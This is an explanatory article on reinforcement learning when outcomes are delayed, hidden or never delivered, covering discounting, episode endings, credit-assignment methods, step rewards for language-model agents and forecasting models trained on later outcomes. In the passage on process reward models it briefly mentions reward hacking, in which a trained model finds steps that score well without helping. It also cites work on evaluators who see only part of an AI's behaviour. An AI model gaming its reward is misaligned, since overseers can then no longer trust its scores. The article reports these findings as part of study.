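# Reward signals for outcomes that are delayed, unobserved or never delivered

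## What is a reward signal, and who may fail to see the outcome?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A designer who wants a program to play good chess gives it +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The program plays many games, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that it earns high rewards more often. The win is the outcome the designer wants, and the +1 is the reward signal that stands for it. In chess the difference hardly matters, because the program and its designer can both see who won and the reward arrives at once. It matters a good deal when the outcome is delayed or unseen. A medical treatment may take years to show its effect, a household robot may break something that nobody notices, and a donor to a charity may never learn whether the money helped.

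### The basic vocabulary

The standard terms come from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. The *agent* is the system that chooses actions, and everything outside it is the *environment*, which at any moment is in some *state*. At each time step the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In one of the textbook's examples, an office robot that collects empty soda cans gets a reward of +1 for each can, −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it, and zero most of the time.

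Sutton and Barto treat the reward as computed outside the agent, even when the hardware that computes it is inside a robot's body. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The *evaluator* is whoever or whatever assigns the reward, which may be a person with a rating form, a second trained model, or a few lines of code.

In the simplest models the agent sees the whole state, but usually it gets only an *observation*, such as the picture from one camera. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) describes the environment's state as in general private from the agent. The usual model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, and software follows it closely. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), each step computes the next state, then derives an observation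 for the agent and, separately, a reward that depends on the true states before and after the action. An agent can therefore be rewarded or penalized for something it cannot see, as when a simulator subtracts a point because a robot knocked over a vase behind its back.

The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{i>t} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} R_i = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots$$

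Here γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward. At γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37, and one that arrives 1,000 steps from now as about 0.00004, so even a visible outcome can carry almost no weight if it comes late. Omitting the discount can also cause problems, as in the textbook's example of a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, and fails to improve. Escaping in ten steps and escaping in ten thousand both return 1, so the reward gives the robot no reason to escape sooner.

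A *value function* estimates the return to be expected from a given state under a given policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Because the return satisfies $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, an algorithm can learn before a run ends. It can add the reward it has just received to the discounted estimate for the next state, then move its old estimate towards that sum. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. It is one of the tools for *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward.

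### How an episode ends

An *episode* is one bounded run of interaction, such as a game or a trip through a maze. In the Gymnasium library, *termination* means that an episode ended because the task was over, for example because the king was in checkmate or the robot had fallen. *Truncation* means that a time limit ended the episode while the task could have continued. Researchers impose such limits to restart the agent often and from varied positions. OpenAI Gym, the library Gymnasium descends from, did not clearly distinguish termination from truncation.

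Mistaking a time limit for a real ending makes an algorithm's value estimates wrong. In the textbook's pole-balancing task, a cart keeps a hinged pole upright and earns +1 for every step without failure. With γ = 0.99, an agent that can balance forever has a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If a time limit stops each run at step 1,000 with the pole still upright, an algorithm that treats the cutoff as a real ending assumes that no reward follows and pulls its estimate for that last position towards 1. A moment earlier, it was pulling the estimate for an identical position towards 100. The estimate settles between the two, below the correct value of 100.

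Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the repair. The target $y$ towards which the algorithm moves its estimate, after a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, should be

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task is over} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, time-outs included} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the current value estimate. At the cut-off the pole-balancer's target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, in agreement with the rest of the run. Pardo and colleagues tried the correction on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained it in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

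Some time limits don't need the repair. If the limit is part of the task, rewards after it do not count, and the agent should instead know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem of two states. In state A, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to state B for +1, but B is a trap that gives -1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalty arrives. Similarly, once the Hopper agent could see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall, to gain extra distance. How an episode ends therefore determines whether the agent has any reason to care about what comes after. In an example from Towers and colleagues, a racing car whose episode terminates at the finish line may cross it heading for a crash, while one whose episode is only truncated there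 has reason to drive as if the race continued, even if that makes it somewhat slower.

Current software routinely supports the distinction between termination and truncation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents separate flags for the two as part of the standard interface, and *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, stores the last observation of each finished episode so that an algorithm can still estimate a value from it. But the algorithm learns this estimate from rewards that arrived in other runs, so if no run lasted long enough for a late outcome to earn a score, the estimate doesn't include that outcome.

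### The word "received"

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal or purpose can be well described as maximizing the expected running total of "a received scalar signal". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among the presuppositions that frame the field. Its objection is mainly to "scalar", because a single number forces a ranking on things that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. Late and hidden outcomes instead challenge the assumption that the signal is "received".

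In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of goal by where the reward signal comes from. A goal is *subjective* if the signal is in the agent's own observations or the agent can compute it from them. It is *objective* if an outside observer supplies the signal, typically the designer, who may see more than the agent does. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can express a goal exactly when the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory, which require, for instance, being able to rank any two prospects and never ranking them in a circle. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, fixes how far a preference between two futures shrinks when the same step comes before both.

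Subjective goals are preferences over sequences of the agent's observations and actions, while objective goals are preferences over sequences of the *designer's* observations. The theorem therefore does not cover goals about outcomes that leave no trace in either sequence. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) conclude that if an agent only ever receives observations, what it "wants" must take the form of steering its own observable experience. But a person who wants a stranger's child to stay healthy does not seem to want anything of that form.

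### Three questions and the cases they produce

Discussions of difficult rewards tend to conflate three questions: when the outcome occurs, who observes it (the agent, the evaluator, both or neither), and whether the learning algorithm ever receives a number for it.

Whether a reward signal arrives and whether anyone sees the outcome can vary separately. An evaluator may promptly score a repair by how confident the mechanic's report sounds, although nobody has seen whether the repair worked. An agent can also see the outcome but receive no reward signal. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use the example of a robot that waters house plants and learns from its owners' approval. When the owners are away, the plants still need water and the robot can still see them, but the approval stops. The usual model doesn't cover this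 case because it assumes that the agent always observes its reward (*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, 2025).

A missing reward is also different from a reward of zero. In a task with *sparse* rewards, nearly every reading is zero, but each zero is a true reading. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes this from a reward that exists but that the agent cannot observe. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested what happens when an algorithm treats the two as the same. Their simulated robot earned +1 for watering a dry plant, but saw that reward only if it requested monitoring, and each request subtracted 0.2 from its reward. When the algorithm recorded every unseen reward as zero, the robot ended up requesting monitoring all the time. This was partly because an unmonitored watering then appeared to be worth 0 and a monitored one 0.8, though that explains only the requests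 at the plants, not those in between. With an algorithm that instead learned to predict the missing rewards, the robot soon stopped requesting monitoring.

Put together, the answers give the following cases.

| Case | When does the outcome occur? | Who observes it? | Does the algorithm get a number for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate outcome | At the action | Agent and evaluator | Yes, at once |
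| Delayed outcome | Later in the same episode | Agent and evaluator | Yes, late |
| Post-episode outcome | Usually after the episode | Evaluator, eventually | Only if training waits for it |
| Hidden from the agent | At any time | Evaluator only | Yes |
| Hidden from the evaluator | At any time | Agent, or nobody | It gets a number, but one based on something else |
| Undelivered outcome | At any time, or never | Usually nobody | No |

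The cases overlap in practice. An outcome that becomes known only after the episode is normally hidden from the agent too, and an outcome that occurs during the episode can still count as post-episode if it becomes known too late.

Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* has an example that fits the bottom row. Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice is the agent, her donation is the action, and a child's escape from malaria is the outcome. If the donation works, she usually does not see the result when it happens, and may never see it. Probably nobody else sees it either, because a child saved from infection by a bed net looks just like a child whom no infected mosquito ever bit. No record exists from which to compute a reward. If Alice could learn only from reward, her position would be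 what Mohammedalamen and Bowling call hopeless, because she could never tell which policy was best and any of them might be. She does better because she can also read about malaria and reason about nets.

Small changes to Alice's story would move it to a higher row of the table. Suppose the foundation could trace the effect of her gift and wrote to her about it two years later. If her whole life as a donor is one episode, the outcome is delayed. If each donation is a separate episode that ends with the bank transfer, the letter reports a post-episode outcome, and she can learn from it only if feedback on a finished episode still counts. Suppose instead that an adviser studies health surveys from the region and grades each of her gifts, but never shows her the surveys. Alice can't see the outcome, but she still receives a grade. If the adviser saw only her receipt and the charity's brochure,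 the grades would arrive just as regularly but have no connection to malaria. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses human evaluators in this position, who judge an AI system's behaviour after seeing only part of it. The outcome would be immediate only if Alice went to a clinic and gave a sick child medicine that cured the child in front of her.

An outcome can go undelivered even though it could be delivered. Kosoy distinguishes rewards that the agent does not perceive from rewards that no experiment could reveal. The people Alice wants to help exist, and someone willing to pay for a survey could measure how they are doing. If she cared instead about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affected nothing observable, no experiment could measure how it was doing. Kosoy's formal results apply to goals that an experiment can test, including Alice's.

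## How does an agent learn which action earned a late reward?

When a reward comes late but within the episode, the learning algorithm still receives it, and the difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which actions earned it. For example, one early action might decide the result of a 500-step episode whose only reward comes at the end. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that reward is weighted by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, at the early action. A reward of 0.01 on the next step would outweigh a final reward of 1.

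Raising γ to 0.999 brings the weight back up to about 0.6, but then everything else that happens in the episode counts too, which causes a problem researchers call *variance*. Suppose the early action is worth 1 point, and 500 chance events after it each add or subtract 1. The final total then varies by about 22 points (√500) from run to run. An agent that only compares totals needs roughly 4,000 episodes with the action and 4,000 without it for the 1-point difference to reach twice its standard error. It also has to judge hundreds of other actions from the same final total.

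### Whole returns, single steps and traces

Most algorithms assign credit using a value function. An action that leads from a low-value state to a high-value one was probably good. These algorithms therefore have to propagate the late reward back to the values of early states.

In a simple example, an agent passes through three states, A, B and C, in that order. Leaving C ends the episode and gives a reward of +1. There is no discounting, so the correct value of every state is 1. All estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

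The simplest target is the whole return, which is the total reward that follows a state. The algorithm waits for the episode to end, then moves its estimate for every visited state towards that state's return. This is called *Monte Carlo* learning. After one episode, the estimates for A, B and C are all 0.5.

*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning, which Sutton set out in 1988, does not wait. It bootstraps after each step, and the amount by which the old estimate missed is the TD error:

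$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

In the first episode, the steps from A to B and from B to C produce no error because every estimate is still 0. Only C's estimate changes, rising to 0.5. B's estimate first rises in the second episode, because C's is now above 0, and A's first rises in the third.

*Eligibility traces* are a compromise between one-step TD learning and Monte Carlo. Each state gets a mark of 1 when the agent visits it, and the mark is multiplied by γλ on every later step, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. Each TD error updates the value of every marked state in proportion to its mark. With λ = 0.9, the marks at the end of the first episode are 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for A, so the final +1 changes all three values. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives something close to Monte Carlo.

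| Method | A, B, C after one episode | A, B, C after three episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole returns | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 |
| One-step TD | 0, 0, 0.50 | 0.13, 0.50, 0.88 |
| Traces, λ = 0.9 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.84, 0.88 |

Whole returns look best here only because nothing in the chain happens by chance. If a coin flip worth 10 points were added between B and C, every whole return from A would vary with the coin. One-step TD would update A towards the running estimate for B, which averages over many flips, but that estimate may be wrong for a long time. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates TD needs to correct its errors can grow exponentially with the delay, and so can the number of state estimates whose variance a late reward increases under Monte Carlo. Traces reduce the trade-off but don't remove it. At λ = 0.9,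 a state visited 100 steps ago has a mark of about 0.00003.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

A designer who knows something about the task can add rewards along the way, but the agent may learn to collect those rewards instead of completing the task. If a maze robot gets +1 for every step towards the exit and loses nothing for a step back, it can collect unlimited reward by walking back and forth.

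*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ that scores how promising each state is, called the potential, and adds the change in potential to every reward:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If Φ for the maze robot is minus the number of steps to the exit, and there is no discounting, a step towards the exit earns +1, a step away earns −1, and a walk in a circle earns nothing in total. A robot that starts ten steps away collects 10 extra points by the time it gets out, whichever route it takes.

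The same cancellation happens in general. Over an episode of T steps the discounted additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and nothing the agent does can change the state it started from. Seen from any state s, shaping shifts the value of every available action by the same −Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, state this as a lemma: two sets of action values that differ only by a function of the state lead to the same best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell had established the result for shaping in 1999.

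The condition on final states is needed because, if some episodes end at a high potential and others at a low one, the leftover term depends on the agent's choices and can change which policy is best. The guarantee also means that shaping cannot repair a badly chosen reward. The undiscounted maze robot still has no reason to hurry, since a fast escape and a slow one both return 11 with shaping.

Shaping also doesn't make the late reward arrive any earlier. The ideal potential would be the correct value function, but that is what the agent is trying to learn. With a poorer potential, the algorithm still has to propagate the final reward back through all the steps. Lin and colleagues call shaping ineffective when the only feedback is one number at the end.

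### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed moving a late reward to earlier steps. Their method, RUDDER, trains a recurrent neural network, which reads an episode in order and remembers earlier steps, to predict the final return at every step. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 10, and the predictions after its five steps are 2, 2, 9, 9 and 10. The redistributed rewards are 2, 0, 7, 0 and 1, so the third action immediately gets most of the credit and the total is still 10. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, an extra reward at the end makes up the difference. Every episode therefore keeps its original return, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

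In the ideal case, the expected reward for a step equals the difference between two successive action values in the original task. The agent's current action then doesn't change the reward it should expect later, so learning the value of an action reduces to averaging its immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a watch repairer deciding whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known and the repair costs come at once, but the delivery costs come later. If the repairer adds the average delivery cost to each repair as it happens, the repairer has only one average left to estimate. Past deliveries may also show that bad weather explains many of the high delivery costs, which keeps the repairer from attributing those costs to the brand.

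The tests included a small task in which only the first two moves of a 20-move episode mattered. The right pair of moves lost 50 points at once and gained 150 at the end, while any other opening gained 50 at once and nothing later. RUDDER learned this far faster than eligibility traces or three forms of shaping, and its lead grew exponentially with the delay. But the researchers had designed their artificial tasks to expose the weaknesses of the rival methods. On 52 Atari video games RUDDER had a modest advantage, scoring higher on 29 while a standard algorithm scored higher on 23. The gains were clearest on four games the researchers had picked for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers warn that the method has trouble with very long sequences and can create spurious rewards when the predictor is wrong.

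### Catch with delayed rewards

Three years later, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, tried a more direct link between a reward and the moment that earned it. Their agent stores a representation of every state so far in the episode and learns to predict each reward as a sum of contributions from those states:

$$r_t \approx g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t)$$

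The term b is the current state's own contribution, c is the contribution of each past state, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that marks when past states matter. After training, c(s) estimates how much later reward the agent gains by having been in state s, however far off that reward is. Raposo and colleagues call this estimate the *synthetic return*. They add it to the ordinary reward when the agent enters s, and the agent learns from the sum by TD learning.

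The idea was tested on Catch, a game on a 7 × 7 grid in which a ball falls from the top and the agent slides a paddle along the bottom to meet it. Each episode has 20 balls. In the standard game, each catch earns +1 immediately, and most algorithms learn it easily. In the delayed version, the agent receives its total reward only at the last step, so an agent that caught seven balls gets +7 but isn't told which seven it caught.

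The baseline, a well-established deep reinforcement learning agent called IMPALA, learned the standard game but averaged only 13 catches out of 20 on the delayed version, over four training runs of 200 million steps. The same agent with synthetic returns consistently caught all 20 after 60 million steps. Its synthetic return spiked at each catch and dipped slightly at each miss, in effect restoring the immediate reward that the researchers had removed. The baseline also needed a discount factor of 0.99 for its best result, whereas the agent with synthetic returns succeeded with 0.90, which multiplies a reward 100 steps away by about 0.00003.

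Delay alone makes Catch hard. A second task, Key-to-Door, also puts unrelated rewards between an action and the reward it earns. The agent can first pick up a key, which earns no reward. It then spends 60 steps collecting apples for +1 each, and at the end it can open a door for +5 if it has the key. The baseline agent learned to collect the apples but never learned to pick up the key reliably. The agent with synthetic returns learned to do both.

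These results come from small grids. The method also has weak points, which its inventors describe. It assumes that each state matters for only one later reward. When several earlier states predict the same reward equally well, the method does not determine which one gets the credit. It can also count a reward twice, which RUDDER and potential-based shaping rule out by construction. On the Atari game Skiing, where all penalties for missed gates come at the end, the agent reached human performance in about 1/25 as many steps as the previous best, but the published curves show the best four of 40 runs.

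Most later work divides the final score among the actions in an episode. Lin and colleagues cut each episode in two at a random point and train a network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the known total. An action's reward is then the average change in the network's score for the episode so far when that action is included.

### Twelve decisions, one weekly score

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a trial due to start in autumn 2026. About 75 cardiac rehabilitation patients will use a phone app for 36 weeks. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, the algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion to be active. It tries to improve how the patient feels about exercise, which a weekly survey measures, so it gets at most one score for every 12 decisions. When a patient skips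 the survey, the algorithm uses an estimate instead.

There is a further delay. Too many suggestions may make the app seem less useful, and that lowers the exercise score only a week or more later. The researchers use shaping to bring this cost forward. Their potential is the estimated usefulness of the app, ê, so the reward for week w becomes

$$R_{w+1} = \hat{b}_{w+1} + \gamma\,\hat{e}_{w+1} - \hat{e}_w$$

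where b̂ is the estimated exercise score. To split the weekly number, they also fit a model that gives each of the 12 decisions its own reward, with the 12 rewards adding up as closely as possible to the week's total. The model draws on measurements that arrive in between, such as the patient's step count in the four hours after a decision. These measurements only help to divide the weekly score. Using an early measurement in place of the outcome is a different step, with its own risks.

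So far the results come from a simulator built from the records of 28 participants in an earlier trial. The standard algorithm, with or without shaping, did no better than sending suggestions by coin flip. Only the variant that combined shaping with redistribution did better. Its gain was small when the simulated suggestions had weak or moderate effects and clear only when the effects were strong.

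The researchers chose that combination for the trial but did not test redistribution without shaping, so the comparison can't show whether shaping contributed anything. The simulator follows the same expert diagram of causes and effects that guides the redistribution, which probably favours the method. Real patients may not fit the diagram as well.

### One reward at the end of a long task

The same problem now arises on a much larger scale in language models that write code or search the web. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for such models, most of which propose new methods. A hard mathematics problem can take more than 30,000 *tokens*, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In one software engineering set-up, a task averaged about 64 rounds of action and response and 131,000 tokens. A checker typically returns one number at the end,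 for success or failure.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Each attempt gets the score

$$A = \frac{R - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

and every token in the attempt gets that same score. If two attempts out of eight succeed, every token in those two gets about +1.73 and every token in the other six gets about −0.58. This is the whole-return approach again, with its old weakness. As Zhang points out, one wrong tool call on the third turn brings the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it.

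One remedy is to reward each step using a *process reward model*, a second model trained to score the steps of an attempt. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that training one usually requires expensive step-by-step labels. *My FAULT* (2026) notes that learned step rewards can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained finds steps that score well without helping. According to *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a learned value function can predict returns well overall but still rank individual actions unreliably, especially far from the final reward, where the ranking is most needed.

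*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) computes step rewards without a learned judge. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the model from before training is used to measure the gap, which is how improbable that copy rates the correct answer given the transcript so far. Each call's reward is the logarithm of the gap before it divided by the gap after it, so a search that halves the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, and one that leaves it unchanged earns 0. If the gap goes from 4 to 4 to 2 to 1, the three calls earn 0, 0.69 and 0.69. The sum depends only on the first and last gaps, as in potential-based shaping, so padding an attempt with extra searches gains nothing. In the reported runs, Tao and colleagues relax this slightly by giving each call a share of the progress over the next few calls, because a search may only list links and the useful page may be opened later. They then combine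 these rewards with the GRPO score.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches over a fixed collection of documents, training raised a small model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a larger model's from 8.4 to 42.6. The starting scores are from before any of this training, so the gains don't isolate the effect of the step rewards.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes a whole-episode score with a noisier score for each step and varies the mixture from one decision to the next. But assigning credit to individual steps is not always possible, even in principle. Zhang proves that a record of the text, the action and the reward may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent takes route 1 whenever a hidden switch is on, takes route 2 whenever it is off, and always succeeds. The logs would be the same whether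 route 1 always works and route 2 works only when the switch is off, or route 2 always works and route 1 works only when the switch is on. One remedy is to restore the environment to exactly the same state and try the other route, which a simulator may allow but a live website usually does not.

### When no reward arrives

All these methods need a reward, or something equivalent, that has already arrived. RUDDER fits its predictor to finished episodes with known returns, and synthetic returns come from a model of rewards the agent has received. Shaping can provide a signal earlier, but that signal is the designer's guess, and it cancels out by the end of the episode. In GRPO, if all eight attempts fail, each attempt's reward equals the group mean, so every token gets a score of 0. The step rewards of Tao and colleagues still distinguish good searches from bad ones in that case, but only because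 someone supplied the correct answer before training.

These methods therefore have no reward to divide when the outcome arrives after the episode has closed. If the delayed game of Catch stopped one step before it delivered the total reward, every recorded return would be 0. The predictor would learn to predict 0, and an exact redistribution would give each of the 20 catches a reward of 0.

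## What if training has to wait for the outcome, or it never comes?

When an outcome arrives after the episode has ended, the direct solution is to store the episode and update the agent once the reward is known. The stored record, called a *trajectory*, contains what the agent observed and did, with the reward left blank until the outcome arrives. The learning algorithm hardly has to change, because it uses the reward only when it updates the agent. But the agent may change during the wait, and some outcomes never arrive.

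### Forecasts that wait a day for their reward

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system of this kind for language models that forecast events. Every day it collects about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. One example asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain day will be 84–85°F. At 20:00 the model searches the web at least once and then states a probability. It makes four separate attempts at each question, and the system stores each attempt along with its searches. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened and fills in the reward

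$$r = -(p - y)^2$$

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It then trains the model on the completed trajectories with GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task.

This reward is the negative of the *Brier score*, and it is highest on average when the stated probability is correct. If an event has a 70% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. The penalty for a forecast of 50% is 0.25 whatever the outcome, which makes it a useful baseline.

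Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally improved over the eight days, and so did *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. On a separate benchmark with at most 50 questions a day, the trained models sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search. However, the models could look up the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, so part of the gain may come from learning to find other people's forecasts.

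On this timetable, the model also always learns from slightly old attempts. It answers the new questions at 20:00 and trains on the previous day's at 20:30, so it has already been updated by the time the rewards for the new questions arrive. Researchers call these old attempts *stale*, or off-policy, data.

A gap of one update is small, and GRPO partly corrects for it. It multiplies each token's score by the ratio of the current model's probability of producing that token to the old model's, and it stops rewarding changes that push the ratio far from 1. But if the outcome took a year and the model trained daily, each trajectory would come from a model hundreds of updates old and might consist of choices the current model would rarely make. The designer could avoid this by not updating the model for a year, but the model would learn nothing while it waited.

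### Replaying events that are already over

A quicker approach is to use past events and hide their outcomes from the model. This works for forecasting because a forecast normally doesn't affect the event. Once a launch has succeeded, the designer can immediately score any forecast of it. It would not work for a model that chooses medical treatments, because a patient's record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received.

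In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was again the negative Brier score. In a second set of experiments, they added about 100,000 machine-generated questions.

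The main risk of training on past events is that the answer leaks to the model. The model may know it from its original training, or a search may return an article written after the event. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that a model that remembers the outcome doesn't need to search or reason, so training on that question teaches neither skill. Using only events from after the model's original training avoids remembered outcomes, but it leaves less data, all from one period. A model trained only on forecasts from an economic boom may do badly in a recession.

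Turtel and colleagues dated every test forecast after the last training question had resolved, and they used another model to find and exclude test questions whose headlines gave away the answer. They also kept only test questions whose original closing date had passed, because choosing questions that resolved early can leak the answer. A question such as "Will this happen before December?" can resolve in June only if the answer is yes, so a set of such questions that had resolved by June would contain no negative answers.

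Waiting for the real outcome avoids most of these problems, because the answer does not exist when the model makes its forecast. In FutureWorld, the drawbacks are a day's delay and a slightly out-of-date model.

### The drift towards 0% and 100%

In the 2025 experiments, standard GRPO pushed the model towards extreme forecasts. Of its test forecasts, 39.3% fell in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model reasoned that this was very unlikely and answered 0.000.

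Turtel and colleagues blame the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model forecasts 90% in one attempt and 100% in another. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't. Over many events the 90% forecast does better, because the 100% forecast's rare large losses outweigh its frequent small gains. But after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the better attempt always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 100% forecast gets +1 nine times out of ten, so training favours it.

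Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the extreme tenths, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. Penalizing such text and using the larger training set reduced both problems, and 13.1% of forecasts were then extreme. Training repeatedly on the same questions also causes extreme forecasts, since each outcome is either 0 or 1 and the model can memorize it. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed the model each question only once, in date order.

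Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used a reward that punishes false certainty more heavily, the *log score*:

$$r = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If an event fails to happen, the logarithmic score is −2.3 for a forecast of 90% and −6.9 for a forecast of 99.9%. Under the Brier score, the same two forecasts would lose 0.81 and almost 1. The researchers subtracted the group's mean reward from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 past events, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. All test forecasts came later. A separate language model read later news to determine each outcome, and the researchers discarded events that it could not settle with high confidence.

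The table gives the main results of both studies. The last column shows the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Lower is better in both columns.

| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket (2025 study) | 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | Same model trained, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
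| | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting site (2026 study) | 32B model before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | Same model trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Untrained 235B model | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Training on outcomes clearly helped in both studies. The 2025 model still did much worse than the market, although simulated one-share bets on every test question made a $52 profit on stakes of $433. Nearly all of that profit came from questions the market priced at 40–60%. Before training, the 2026 model scored barely better than it would have by answering 50% to every question. Much of its gain could come from correcting badly calibrated probabilities, and the study doesn't test whether rescaling the original probabilities would have worked as well.

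Three of the five researchers on the 2025 study and all four on the 2026 study work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary method generated the 2025 study's additional training questions. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the results, although it has published the 2026 model and data for others to check. Neither study tested training that waits for outcomes in real time. The 2025 study used past questions, and the 2026 study trained entirely offline.

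### What waiting costs in theory

Theorists have worked out the cost of waiting in a simpler setting, the *multi-armed bandit*. An agent repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms, and sees a reward only for the arm it chose. Its *regret* after T rounds is the average reward it has lost compared with always choosing the best arm:

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\right]$$

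Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the arm chosen in round t.

If each arm's average reward stays the same over time, delay adds only a limited amount to the regret. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved the bound

$$R_T^{\text{delayed}} \le R_T^{\text{undelayed}} + \sum_{a}\Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[G_a]$$

where Δₐ is how much worse arm a is than the best arm, and Gₐ is the largest number of results from arm a that are outstanding at any one time. Suppose a clinic treats one patient a day with one of two treatments and learns each result 100 days later. If the worse treatment succeeds 10 percentage points less often, waiting adds at most 0.1 × 100 = 10 lost successes to the bound. That figure is the same whether the clinic treats 1,000 patients or 100,000.

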